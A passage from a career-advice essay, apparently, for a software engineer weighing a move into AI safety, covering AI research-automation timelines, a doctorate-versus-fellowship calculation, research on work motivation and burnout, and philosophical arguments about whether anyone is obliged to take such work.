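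Fixed conditions won't catch the slow buildup of pressure that Sharma described, so she should also review the decision every six months or so with people whose income doesn't depend on the company. Even when a condition is met, leaving isn't always right. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving if the company has very few safety staff, because the danger remains after they go and fewer people are left to reduce it.

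## Is there still time to prepare if AI may soon do the research?

The engineer could spend several years preparing before she does any safety work. A doctorate would improve her chances of leading a research team, and a few years in a government department would teach her how officials make decisions. But by the time she finished, AI might be doing the research, or companies and governments might already have made the decisions she hoped to influence. How long she can reasonably spend preparing depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability.

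The most important level of AI capability here is the ability to do AI research without human help. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, Benjamin Todd said that once AI can do this, each leading company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers. Five years of progress might take one year, leaving people little time to correct mistakes.

### Three scenarios

Todd described three scenarios. In the short scenario, staff at the leading companies are right that they will have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any job a person can do at a computer, might follow between 2028 and 2030. In the medium scenario, they have underestimated the obstacles and computing power grows more slowly, so the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s. In the long scenario, current methods become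 too expensive to scale up and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

Some people argue that everyone should act as if the short scenario were true. The world would be least prepared for it, so each person's work would count for more, and anyone who turned out to be wrong could change plans later. Todd replied that a student starting college now might not graduate before 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 to 100 times as much as a new graduate. The graduate may therefore do more good by betting on the medium scenario, even at the risk of being too late.

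Todd's compromise is to plan for a date somewhat later than the short scenario. As people gain experience their ability to help rises, while the value of each unit of help falls because more people are working on the problem. Todd put the best year for impact where the two curves cross. That isn't quite right. If the good someone does in a year is her ability *A* multiplied by the leverage *L* of her work, it peaks when

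growth rate of *A* = rate of decline of *L*

wherever the curves happen to cross.

A graduate who improves tenfold over ten years improves by about 26% a year. If leverage falls by 20% a year, as in the earlier example of delayed donations, the graduate gains about 1% from each year of waiting (1.26 × 0.8 = 1.01). If the graduate improves a hundredfold, the upper figure, the gain is 27% a year. A senior official who improves by 5% a year loses 16% with each year of delay. These numbers are rough, and leverage may collapse suddenly instead of falling smoothly, but they show why the official should act now while the graduate may have reason to wait.

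80,000 Hours also tells people at the leading AI companies that their influence may disappear soon, and notes that public opinion on AI has not yet divided along party lines. An official who could get a testing requirement into a bill this year shouldn't take a sabbatical to study machine learning. The engineer is somewhere in between. She would gain little by waiting to move into security, since she already has much of what the job requires, but she is a beginner at research.

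### How much of the research can AI do already?

In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

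OpenAI's staff also changed which tasks they handed over, so better delegation may explain some of the rise. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the agents took on more programming and experiments during the year but rarely did high-level planning. Researchers at OpenAI criticised the agents' judgement but said the company's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for its GPT-6.2 Astra model, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

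METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. She reasons that progress also depends on computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both experiments and labour. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder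 to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her rough estimate is a factor of ten.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published measure covers clearly defined tasks, which may be easier to speed up than open-ended research.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a month earlier, found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

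That fits OpenAI's figures easily. Suppose tasks of two to eight hours make up half of all research and agents complete 40% of them. Agents then save at most 20% of the work, so research goes 1.25 times as fast, or less after counting the time spent checking results. It is harder to reconcile with METR's conclusion. Google may use AI less effectively than Anthropic, or METR may have given AI too much credit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when unreleased models are included.

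The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. It concluded that they could "not yet" do its staff's jobs, according to Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But an effect that is small this year could be large in two years. Todd gives an example in which AI can do 0.5% of a job and its share grows eightfold each year. The share reaches 4% after one year, 32% after two, and practically the whole job after three. In November, Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that AI would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. A trend that steep could also flatten at any point.

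Most of these figures describe work on making AI more capable. Empirical safety research involves similar programming and experiments, so agents will probably take over its routine parts at about the same time. The rest may take longer, because it's harder to check whether a new test would catch a model that lies than whether a change made a model faster.

### A doctorate or a fellowship

Suppose the engineer has two offers for 2027, a six-month fellowship and a four-year doctorate. After the fellowship, she would produce one unit of safety research a year. During the doctorate, courses and teaching would limit her to half a unit a year, but after graduating she would produce two. Her work counts only if she does it before AI takes over the research. These figures and the probabilities in the table are illustrative.

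The last two columns of the table show her output as a share of the field's total, in parts per 100,000. The table uses shares because, under the doubling rule, a year of work is worth less when other people do more.

| Scenario | Probability | AI takes over after | Field's total output | Fellowship | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 3 years | 15,000 units | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| Medium | 45% | 8 years | 60,000 units | 12.5 | 16.7 |
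| Long | 25% | 30 years | 600,000 units | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Weighted average | | | | 11.9 | 12.8 |

In the medium scenario, for example, the doctorate gives her four years at half a unit a year and four at two units a year, for a total of ten units out of 60,000.

The doctorate is slightly ahead at these probabilities. It leads by about four points in both the medium and the long scenario, so it hardly matters how she divides the probability between those two. The fellowship leads by nearly seven points in the short scenario, so it is the better choice if she thinks that scenario is more than about 38% likely.

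Jack Clark of Anthropic has estimated a 60% chance that AI will be able to do AI research by the end of 2028. If she gives the short scenario that probability, the fellowship scores 13.9 and the doctorate 11.6. When Todd visited the San Francisco Bay Area in February, many of the forecasters with the best records gave about a 10% chance that it would happen in 2026 alone. Later findings from OpenAI and METR make the 30% in the table look too low.

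The 38% threshold depends heavily on how much the doctorate would improve her work. It falls to 15% if she would produce 1.5 units a year afterwards instead of two, and rises to 60% if she would produce three. Her output after the doctorate should be compared with what she would produce after four years in a research job, where she would also be learning. If the job would bring her up to two units a year by then, the doctorate is the worse choice in all three scenarios. But she gives up much less safety work during a doctorate if her supervisor lets her work on safety almost full-time from the start.

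She could also take the fellowship, work for the rest of the year and then decide about the doctorate. If she knew by then which scenario she was in, this plan would average 13.6, more than either of the other plans. If she had learned nothing and started the doctorate anyway, it would average 11.6. The real average will be somewhere between the two, and the plan works only if a university will still take her a year later.

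### What would be left for a newcomer?

The employers MATS interviewed expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people to carry out technical work. They expect to need more people who can set new research directions, and more who can judge results, direct AI systems and deal with other people. Experienced engineers already get more out of AI tools than juniors do. They notice when the AI has designed a program badly and tell it what to fix, while juniors often accept the code and build on it until someone has to rewrite it.

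This is a problem for beginners, because people usually learn judgement by doing the routine work that agents are taking over. A senior researcher with a few spare hours a week may also prefer to supervise agents instead of a junior colleague. OpenAI surveyed 101 people about a hypothetical trade, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The survey took place at a company with exceptional computing power, so a small nonprofit might choose differently.

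Partial automation can also increase the demand for people. Todd gave the example of cash machines, which roughly halved the number of tellers a bank branch needed. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for another 20 years, until customers moved to online banking. Safety research could go through a similar phase because it has plenty of unfinished work. According to Todd, METR had about 30 promising projects in the spring but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter.

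Cheap AI labour might benefit newcomers most. Todd suggested that a nurse with AI might do work that used to require a doctor, because the AI would supply the missing experience. Similarly, a newcomer with a good idea might use AI to run experiments that used to take a team. Someone suggested to MATS that new lines of research, combined with automated experiments, could speed up safety work considerably.

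The newcomer would still need money and the ability to spot mistakes. OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That is three times the cost of the safety researcher in the earlier donation example. A useful project would cost much less, but a beginner working alone may not have even that much. Experts can miss mistakes too. In October, OpenAI withdrew three AI-generated mathematical manuscripts because of a sign error, the day after publishing them, and revised 14 others.

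So cheap AI labour probably helps people who already have good judgement in some area, even if they are new to AI safety. The engineer has spent six years finding faults in other people's code, but has no practice at telling whether an experiment answers its question. She can test her judgement during the small research project on her ladder of tests by letting agents write the code, listing every mistake she finds, and then asking an experienced researcher what she missed.

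### What to learn, and what to gamble on

Learning to check AI's work should be useful in all three scenarios. In the short scenario, people will have to review many results in very little time, and in the long one, the tools will stay roughly as unreliable as they are now. Skill in managing people and explaining technical matters to officials should also remain valuable, as should savings and contacts in the field who have seen her work.

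Todd expects a skill to become more valuable if AI struggles to do the last part of the job, if the skill makes AI more useful, if society could use much more of what it produces, or if it takes other people a long time to learn. Security work at an AI company seems to meet most of these conditions. But Todd advises people to start from what is valuable now. A student who could become a consultant shouldn't train as a plumber just because plumbing will be harder to automate, since it may be years before plumbers earn more.

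The value of other preparations depends more on the scenario. A doctorate or a ten-year climb through a ministry is most useful in the medium and long scenarios. Learning to write routine experiments by hand makes sense mainly in the long scenario, because agents already do a lot of that work. Leaving the bank without savings for a three-month contract is a bet on the short one. Government experience is harder to classify because officials will have to respond to AI in every scenario, but a one-year placement would become useful much sooner than a law degree.

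If nobody offers her a job or a fellowship, Todd would advise her to spend a year or two learning a useful skill wherever she can, whether at a start-up, in a government department or working on another cause. Since she can't know how long she has, she should ask what each plan would be worth if she had to stop halfway. A year on her bank's security team would already make her more employable in AI security, whereas half a law degree would qualify her for very little.

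## Does a person need to be moved by the problem?

When the engineer read about Coxon's resignation, she was frightened for a week or two. She still believes the danger is real, but on the train she thinks about how anyone could catch a model lying. She wonders whether that is enough, or whether people who work on AI safety ought to feel more than she does.

She could want the job for at least four reasons. She might enjoy the daily work. She might want a catastrophe prevented, no matter who prevents it. She might want to be the person who prevents it. Or she might want the approval of people in the field, some of whom may be her friends by then. Most people probably have a mixture of these motives, and it's hard to tell them apart while a project is going well.

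It becomes easier when something goes wrong. Suppose she spends a year writing a test for deception, and then another team publishes a simpler test that works better. The table shows what she might do if one motive were much stronger than the rest.

| Strongest motive | What she might do next | How long she might stay in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the work | Move to whichever question now looks most fun, useful or not | As long as the work stays interesting |
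| Concern about the outcome | Adopt the other team's test and look for what it misses | Through dull years, unless she wears herself out or decides that the work is useless |
| Wanting to make the difference herself | Look for reasons why the world still needs her test | As long as she has a project of her own |
| Wanting approval | Find out what the people she admires think, and agree | As long as those people stay and think well of her |

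These are guesses based on the nature of each motive, because nobody has followed AI safety workers for long enough to check them. But psychologists have studied interest and concern for others in many jobs.

### Interest in the work

The Association for Psychological Science's *Employee Interests Predict How They Will Perform on the Job* describes a meta-analysis by Christopher Nye and colleagues of 60 studies, covering 15,301 employees and students. Employees whose interests matched their jobs tended to perform better, help colleagues more and stay longer. The match between a person's whole pattern of interests and the job predicted performance better than the strength of the interests alone. Someone who loves computers can still be a poor match for a research job that is mostly writing and meetings.

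A larger meta-analysis, *Interest congruence and performance* (2017), found that performance had a correlation of 0.32 with the match between a worker's interests and the job, and 0.16 with interest alone. The first figure is somewhat higher than Sackett and colleagues' 0.24. If 0.32 is right, the better-matched of two workers does the job better about 60% of the time.

Interest may matter more while someone is learning a job. In *Are you interested?*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2011) found that interest had a correlation of 0.26 with performance in training, compared with 0.14 for performance on the job. Interested people were also slightly less likely to quit. Questionnaires about a particular occupation predicted performance better than those about broad types of interest (0.23 against 0.10). So the engineer should ask whether she enjoys spending an afternoon finding out why an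 experiment gave a strange result, and give little weight to whether AI fascinates her.

She shouldn't expect a good match to make her happy, though. Kevin Hoff and colleagues reviewed 105 studies with 39,602 participants, according to Fickman's *Job Interest Not a Big Predictor of Job Satisfaction*. *Impact of Interest Congruence on Study Outcomes* reports that they found a correlation of only 0.19 between interest match and job satisfaction, so differences in match account for less than 4% of the differences in satisfaction. Hoff thinks people can be very satisfied in any job they don't hate if they have a good supervisor, like their colleagues and are treated fairly.

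That may understate the effect of interest a little, because most of the older studies reduced the match to a single score. *Misfit matters* (2021) argues that a job can offer too little or too much of what someone likes, and that the two often affect satisfaction differently. The engineer might not mind more programming than she wanted, but be miserable with none.

She may also be mistaken to worry that she is the wrong type of person. *Toward whole-person fit assessment* (2025) compared five kinds of match between people and occupations, and found that interests and knowledge generally predicted career choice and success better than personality did.

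None of this research shows that raising someone's interest would raise their performance. People also grow interested in things they find they are good at, which would produce the same correlations. Her work may also change if AI agents take over the programming she enjoys. She could end up reviewing their output all day, which she may like much less.

### Meeting the people who benefit

Some of the best-known evidence that concern for others makes people work harder comes from a university call centre, where paid staff rang former students to ask for donations. Some of the money went to scholarships, but the callers never met the students who received them.

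In *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant, Campbell and colleagues, 2007), 17 fundraising callers read a letter from a scholarship student and then talked to him for about five minutes. Another 12 read the letter and discussed it among themselves, and ten did neither. A month later, those who had met the student were spending 142% more time on the phone each week and raising 171% more money. The other two groups had not changed significantly.

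With only 39 callers, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The assignment wasn't purely random either, because callers met the student if their shift fell when he was free. Grant (2013) says the team replicated the result five times. In one version, a graduate student told callers about archaeological digs they had helped to fund, and the callers' average weekly revenue rose by 406%. *The significance of task significance* (2008) reports further field experiments with callers and lifeguards. Grant was involved in all of this work, and effects this large often shrink when other people repeat an experiment, but it would be surprising if there were no effect at all.

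The engineer can't talk to someone she saved from extinction, but she could meet people who use her work, such as the colleague who runs her test before each release or the official who read her memo. Meeting them would help her persist. In one of Grant and colleagues' laboratory experiments, contact kept people working because it made them feel that their effort had an effect.

Persistence is most valuable in jobs like telephone work, where more calls usually bring in more money. Research also takes judgement, because another twenty hours on the wrong experiment are worth nothing. The nearest evidence on judgement comes from Grant and Berry (2011), who ran two field studies and a laboratory experiment on creativity at work. They found that wanting to help others leads people to consider other points of view, which directs their interest towards ideas that are useful as well as new. This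 suggests that a researcher does best with both an interest in the problem and a desire to help, since interest alone might lead her to a clever test that no company could run.

Concern for others can also make up for a lack of interest. *When Job Performance is All Relative* (Menges, Tussing and colleagues) studied workers in a Mexican factory. Among those who didn't enjoy the work, people with a stronger desire to support their families performed better. The desire gave them energy, but did not reduce their stress.

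So someone might run a nonprofit's payroll well for years because she cares about what the nonprofit does. But the factory workers were working for families they went home to. Menges and colleagues expect family to be an unusually strong motive for that reason, and hardly anyone feels as strongly about 8 billion strangers.

### The zookeepers

Some people describe their work as a calling, meaning they feel made for it and bound to do it. In *The Call of the Wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Keepers with a strong sense of calling identified more closely with their occupation and found more meaning in it. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty and to give up pay, free time and comfort for it.

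An employer can take advantage of people who feel called to their work without meaning to. If a keeper will stay regardless, the zoo has little reason to raise her pay, and she will end up working Sundays. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so we can't tell from it whether the calling caused the sacrifices. The reverse is possible, because someone who has given up a great deal for a job has good reason to start calling it a vocation.

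Keepers with a calling also held their zoos to higher standards. That could be very useful at an AI company. An employee who feels a duty to the public may object when her managers want to release a model without a safeguard they promised, while one who only likes the puzzles may not notice. But the employee who feels that duty may also stay in a job that is harming her after others would have left.

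### Convinced but unmoved

Many people accept the argument about AI risk but don't change what they do. According to *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety*, they say that the work isn't their comparative advantage or that the problem seems impossible. The writer lacked the urge to act in 2016, thought they had it by 2019, and wanted to know what that urge was.

The excuse about comparative advantage will sometimes be true. The engineer can test it by imagining that an employer offers her a suitable job in her own city at her current salary. If she would accept, the obstacle is practical, but if she would look for another reason to refuse, she probably doesn't want to do this work. It's better to know that before she spends a year preparing for it.

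Some people who love the work reply that motivation can be cultivated. They suggest thinking less about extinction and more about what safe AI could do, such as curing diseases or ending poverty, and remembering that the danger threatens one's own family as well as strangers. They also find it a relief that solving this problem might help with all the others they used to feel guilty about neglecting. Sceptics find it suspiciously convenient that one cause should serve every purpose so well. That objection would be serious if these thoughts were the reason for choosing the cause, but someone can choose it on the evidence and then draw encouragement from any thought that helps.

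Others in the field worry more about people who join because they feel they must. An enthusiastic beginner may not be good yet, but will probably practise and improve. Someone who is neither good at the work nor excited by it may be in the wrong job, and research may require enthusiasm in a way that other jobs don't. Obligation can also trap a person who believes both that every day off is a betrayal, because nothing else will matter if the world ends, and that she isn't good enough to help. She can't rest, and working harder never convinces her that she has done enough.

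Nobody has tested whether people who work out of obligation do worse research. The idea that they do fits the evidence on interest, and it is plausible for jobs in which nobody can tell them what to try next. It is much less plausible for work on contracts or accounts, where a conscientious person can do well without enjoying the work, as the factory workers did.

Relying on approval causes a different problem. Imagine a young researcher who works on making AI more capable until friends tell him it's dangerous. He moves to safety, and they say companies would solve his chosen problem anyway. He moves again, and a year later they say the new area is full. Each change may have been right, but he relied on other people's judgement for all of them and now has three half-learned specialisms.

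One proposed remedy is to cultivate qualities that do good under almost any strategy, such as honesty and deep knowledge of a subject. An OpenAI employee with enough integrity might have exposed the company's secret exit agreements without being particularly worried about extinction. This advice is sound but limited, because a newcomer can't assess every research area alone and has to trust somebody at first. The young researcher's mistake was to keep trusting his friends' conclusions without learning how they reached them.

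### What employers mean by mission alignment

The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot Impact wanted people who care deeply about AI risk. Employers call this mission alignment. They look for candidates who can explain in their own terms why the work matters and who, ideally, have made career choices that reflect it. Most of these organisations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries at big technology companies, so they want people who will join for reasons besides money.

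A better reason to want people who are moved by the problem is that a manager in AI safety may never find out whether a test reduced the risk, whereas a manager at a bank finds out within days if a payment system fails. The AI safety manager has to rely on the person who wrote the test to notice that it has stopped being useful and to say so. Someone who cares about the outcome is more likely to do that than someone who only wants another publication.

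Interviews are a poor way to tell whether a candidate cares about the problem. A candidate who wants approval has probably read what the interviewers have read and will sound more committed than anyone. BlueDot Impact says employers treat its free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation. Finishing it does show some interest, but anyone who badly wanted the job, for any reason, would do the same.

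The engineer doesn't have to pretend she is still terrified. She can say that she thinks the risk is real, explain which arguments persuaded her and which didn't, and describe the problem she can't stop thinking about. If an employer turns her down for not being frightened enough, it has probably mistaken her lack of fear for a lack of commitment.

### Wanting to be the one

In the example of Ana and Ben, Ana is better at research, but the two of them would achieve more in total if she took the policy post. She will take it if she cares about the outcome. If she cares about her own achievements, she will go into research instead, and she can truthfully say that it's what she does best.

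Wanting personal credit could also draw people away from operations. A good head of operations may allow an organisation to employ two more researchers, but the researchers' names go on the papers. Most students who run university AI safety groups hope to become researchers, although employers also struggle to find managers and organisers. The students may want credit, but they may also find research more interesting, or be responding to the fact that most fellowships train researchers. The desire for credit probably does distort people's choices, but nobody knows by how much.

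In the 80,000 Hours interview *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), Greenberg, the founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking, said that people in many fields are drawn to the idea that they have special knowledge on which the fate of the world depends. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, remembered feeling something like a high when she first took these risks seriously. She had also believed that she worked hard purely for impact, until she noticed that she wanted her manager and others to admire her for it.

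Regularly calculating one's own counterfactual impact may encourage this motive, because it draws attention to the difference one personally makes. Karnofsky has warned against a heroic attitude to the work. Yet ambition also gets people through long projects, and scientists have long competed for credit. Ambition does damage mainly when someone has to choose between roles, share a result or admit that another team's approach is better.

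Some people make the opposite mistake. They decide that wanting credit is shameful, so they take the dullest job available as a sort of penance. If Ana would be much worse at policy than at research, nobody gains from her choosing policy out of modesty.

### The strain of the work

In 2026 Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or future), AI safety, animal welfare and other causes they consider high-impact. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

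Trouble switching off after work was the most common problem, at 68%. Impostor feelings affected 60%, burnout 59%, guilt 56%, and anxiety or worry 54%. The median respondent chose six problems from the list. According to 80,000 Hours' transcript, 52% said these problems harmed their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Respondents were typically coping but had difficulty resting.

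These figures are rough. With about 80 respondents, chance alone could move the 68% by ten points in either direction. Respondents also chose to take part, and if people who can't switch off were twice as likely to answer as people who can, the true figure would be about 52%. A similar bias would reduce the 45% to 29%. The survey covers several causes, so AI safety workers might be better or worse off than the average respondent.

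It also isn't obvious that people in these fields find it harder to switch off than everyone else. Richter (2025), reporting on research from the University at Buffalo, says nearly three in four employees can't stop thinking about work after hours. The two surveys probably asked different questions, but the comparison gives no reason to think 68% is unusual.

### The stakes or the contracts?

Many people in AI safety blame the strain of their work on its stakes. If a person thinks her work might help prevent extinction, she always has a reason to do another hour of it. In a comment on the survey, Zsolt Kelly Bene called this explanation partly true but flattering. Bene suspected that much of the strain comes from ordinary causes such as long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. Bene compared the survey's results with studies of early academic careers that an AI model had found,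 including surveys by the journal *Nature* of 6,320 doctoral students and 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, and some smaller studies.

| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early academic careers |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% of doctoral students put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Impostor feelings | 60% | 42% of doctoral students in an Australian study had them frequently |
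| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers in a Berlin study were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving over their mental health |

The questions differ too much to compare the percentages row by row. For example, "frequent" impostor thoughts and clinically significant symptoms are both stricter standards than ticking a box. But the two groups seem to have similar complaints.

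Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion. Academia has low pay, too many candidates and little job security, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If people in AI safety are just as unhappy without those problems, the stakes may well be what makes them unhappy.

Bene replied that many of them do have those problems. Fellowships last a few months and often lead to another application. At one time, 63% of all past MATS fellows had applied for funding to continue as independent researchers straight after the programme. Of 18 fellows MATS followed for five months after an extension of the programme, six were doing independent research, three had jobs at established organisations and three were unemployed. Academic contracts are insecure too, but they usually last for years.

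Bene's argument is the stronger one. Anyone who has to find a new position every few months is likely to feel anxious and work late, whatever the position is for. But insecure contracts don't explain everything. About 22% of the people in Greenberg's survey reported a fear of death, which people don't usually attribute to short-term contracts. In Berkeley and San Francisco, some people also live with colleagues and spend weekends with them, so they hear about AI risk outside work too. The stakes and the contracts may make each other's effects worse, since someone who believes that time is short will accept a bad contract more readily.

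A survey comparing strain among permanent and temporary staff in AI safety would help settle the matter. If the stakes are the main cause, both groups should be about equally strained. Until someone runs such a survey, the engineer can at least deal with the cause she can control. She could wait for a job that lasts a year or more, or save enough to cover the gap between two short ones. Having some friends who work on something else would also be sensible.

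### What she can check about herself

People are unreliable judges of their own motives, so she will learn more by imagining particular events than by asking herself whether she cares. Suppose she hears that someone just as good has taken the job she wanted. If she wants the catastrophe prevented, some part of her should be pleased. If she feels only disappointment, she probably wants the job mainly for its own sake or for the kind of person it would make her. That needn't stop her from applying, but she should be careful when comparing a research job with a less visible one.

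She can also imagine that nobody will ever know which work was hers, or that the people she admires have all moved into biosecurity. If the job then looks much less appealing, she might not last long in it. Her behaviour is better evidence. If she reads papers on deception in the evening without being asked, she is interested in the problem, though she may be more interested in the people if she reads only what they are arguing about online.

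Before she leaves the bank, she should make sure she could go back. One person who moved into a supposedly high-impact career described being unproductive and unhappy in it for years. They stayed because friends who were also suffering kept working. When they finally tried to return to their old job with children, they found they could no longer do it as well.

Once she has started, she should pay attention to what motivates her to work. Greenberg borrows the phrase "dirty fuel" for guilt and harsh self-criticism, which often produce good work but can end in burnout. He doesn't recommend giving them up all at once, because people who have always driven themselves this way are afraid they'll stop working. She could first try another way of motivating herself on a small task, such as working with a colleague or promising herself a reward, and see whether the work gets done.

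He also suggests imagining a dial that controls fear. Few people would leave it at maximum, because constant alarm harms sleep and judgement, but most wouldn't turn it to zero either. When Rodriguez tried this, she wanted much less fear than she had, though she had been half convinced that terror was the only accurate response. Some respondents to the survey became less anxious once they began concrete work, so the engineer needn't wait to feel calm before starting.

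If she can't stop thinking about work in the evenings, she could spend a few minutes thinking about a goal unrelated to it. According to Richter, this helps many people but does less for workaholics, who may need more support. If she is tired and resentful after six months and stays only because leaving would feel like a betrayal, she should ask for a different role or a proper break before deciding the field is wrong for her. But if she is doing good work, sleeping well and going whole days without thinking about extinction, she doesn't need to change anything.

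## Is anyone obliged to do this work?

Suppose the engineer concludes that a job in AI security would do more good than any other she could get. She may still have no duty to take it. When MacAskill compared Sophie's options, he ranked careers by "ethical preferability", meaning how much reason a person has to choose each one insofar as she wants to help others, and left aside how much she is obliged to help.

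### From a pond to a career

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that affluent people ought to give substantial help to the victims of a disaster in East Bengal, just as someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in even if it ruins their clothes. A similar argument for working on AI safety has four premises.

1. An AI catastrophe would be terrible for a great many people.
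2. Anyone who can help to prevent something terrible at a moderate cost to herself ought to do so.
3. The engineer can help to prevent an AI catastrophe by working on AI safety.
4. The work would cost her only a moderate amount.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the second is hard to reject after imagining the child in the pond. The third is true only in a weak sense, since on the earlier estimate she has about a 1 in 350,000 chance of making the difference. Unger (1996) argues in *Living High and Letting Die* that it would still be abominable to walk past the pond if a rescue had only a 50% chance of working. Nobody is obliged to wade in for a 1 in 350,000 chance of saving one child, but even a chance that small can create a duty when the stakes are large and the sacrifice is small. For example, an engineer ought to spend an afternoon on work that has a 1 in 350,000 chance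 of preventing a dam failure that would drown a million people.

A lot therefore depends on the fourth premise, which may be true of a security specialist who is bored with her job at a bank but is false of a cellist who would have to give up music.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the engineer ought to help. She might help as much by donating, or by working to prevent pandemics. The argument can single out one career only with the stronger premise that she must do as much good as she can. Cholbi (2020) calls this the maximalist view in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*.

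### Two philosophers who expect a lot

The philosopher Norman Care argued in 1984 that people have to put service to others first when they choose a career. *Moral Rules, Moral Ideals, and Use-Inspired Research* (Kovac, 2007) summarises his reasoning. Much of the world is destitute while other people live in luxury, and efforts to help are inadequate. In these conditions, anyone who can both fulfil herself and contribute to other people's lives must choose a career of service over one that brings only fulfilment. Care also counted the needs of future generations, so his argument is easy to extend to human extinction.

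Care knew he was asking a lot. Cholbi quotes him as writing that a person may be, "in important part, one's career". He thought the need was great enough to justify the sacrifice, but Kovac, who is sympathetic, admits that Care didn't completely justify that claim. The argument is also weaker for AI than for poverty, because anyone can see that people are hungry now, while informed people disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

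Unger goes further and thinks it is seriously wrong for many able law professors not to move to corporate firms and donate most of what they earn. He also thinks philosophers who aren't yet well established should look for work in better-paid fields. Older ones can stay, but they might have to give up metaphysics for socially useful writing that they would enjoy much less. On this view, the engineer might have a duty to join a trading firm and fund safety research instead of doing it.

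Unger expects that hardly anyone, himself included, will come close to meeting these standards in the next several decades. The standards could still be right, because everyone could be failing to do what they should. But Unger also holds that the meaning of moral words varies with context, so in ordinary conversation it can be "perfectly correct" to say we have no such obligations. Feldman (1998), in *Review of Peter Unger, Living High and Letting Die*, argues that this undermines the rest of the book. The problem is specific to Unger's theory of moral language, which someone could reject while still accepting the argument from the pond.

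### Marriages and fair shares

Cholbi rejects the maximalist view by comparing careers with marriages. Stella proposes to Truman, who likes her but not enough to want to marry her. Accepting would delight Stella, her family and their friends, but devastate him. Cholbi thinks Truman has no duty to accept, even if refusing would hurt far more people, because choosing whom to marry is also choosing who he will become. He thinks the same is true of choosing a career, unless the career is wrong in itself, like being an assassin.

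The comparison with marriage is imperfect because people can do a job like accounting reluctantly, whereas a reluctant husband can hardly give Stella what she wants. Many people also think that a country under attack may conscript its citizens into work they hate, but not into marriage. A large enough emergency might therefore limit a person's freedom to choose her work.

Cholbi also distinguishes a career, which is a kind of work, from a job with a particular employer. People are largely free to choose their careers, but within a career they should choose a job that lets them do their fair share to improve the world. If the engineer moved from payment systems to protecting AI models, she could reasonably say she was still a software engineer. The comparison with marriage therefore gives her less reason to refuse that job than to refuse a career in lobbying.

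The idea of a fair share comes from the philosopher Liam Murphy, who in 1993 described improving the world as a duty that people hold together. On his view, each person has to do only what would be required of her if everyone else did their part. Cholbi applies this to Gina, a biochemist who can either do immunology research, which she would enjoy, or lobby for the approval of a drug that could prolong the lives of hundreds of children a year. Lobbying would probably do more good, but several of her classmates could do it equally well. If she had to take this opportunity, she would also have to take the next one like it, and the one after that. Cholbi concludes that Gina does enough by choosing the research.

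For AI safety alone, a fair share could be quite small. Suppose the problem needs 20,000 people for forty years, and 4 million people are able to do the work or pay for it. If they divided it equally, each would owe 0.5% of a forty-year career, or about ten weeks. Paying a researcher $200,000 a year to do those weeks of work instead would cost $40,000, or $1,000 for each year of a forty-year career. The engineer could pay this without leaving her job at the bank. Cholbi thinks people with comfortable lives and a wide choice of jobs owe more than others, so the engineer's share might be several times as large.

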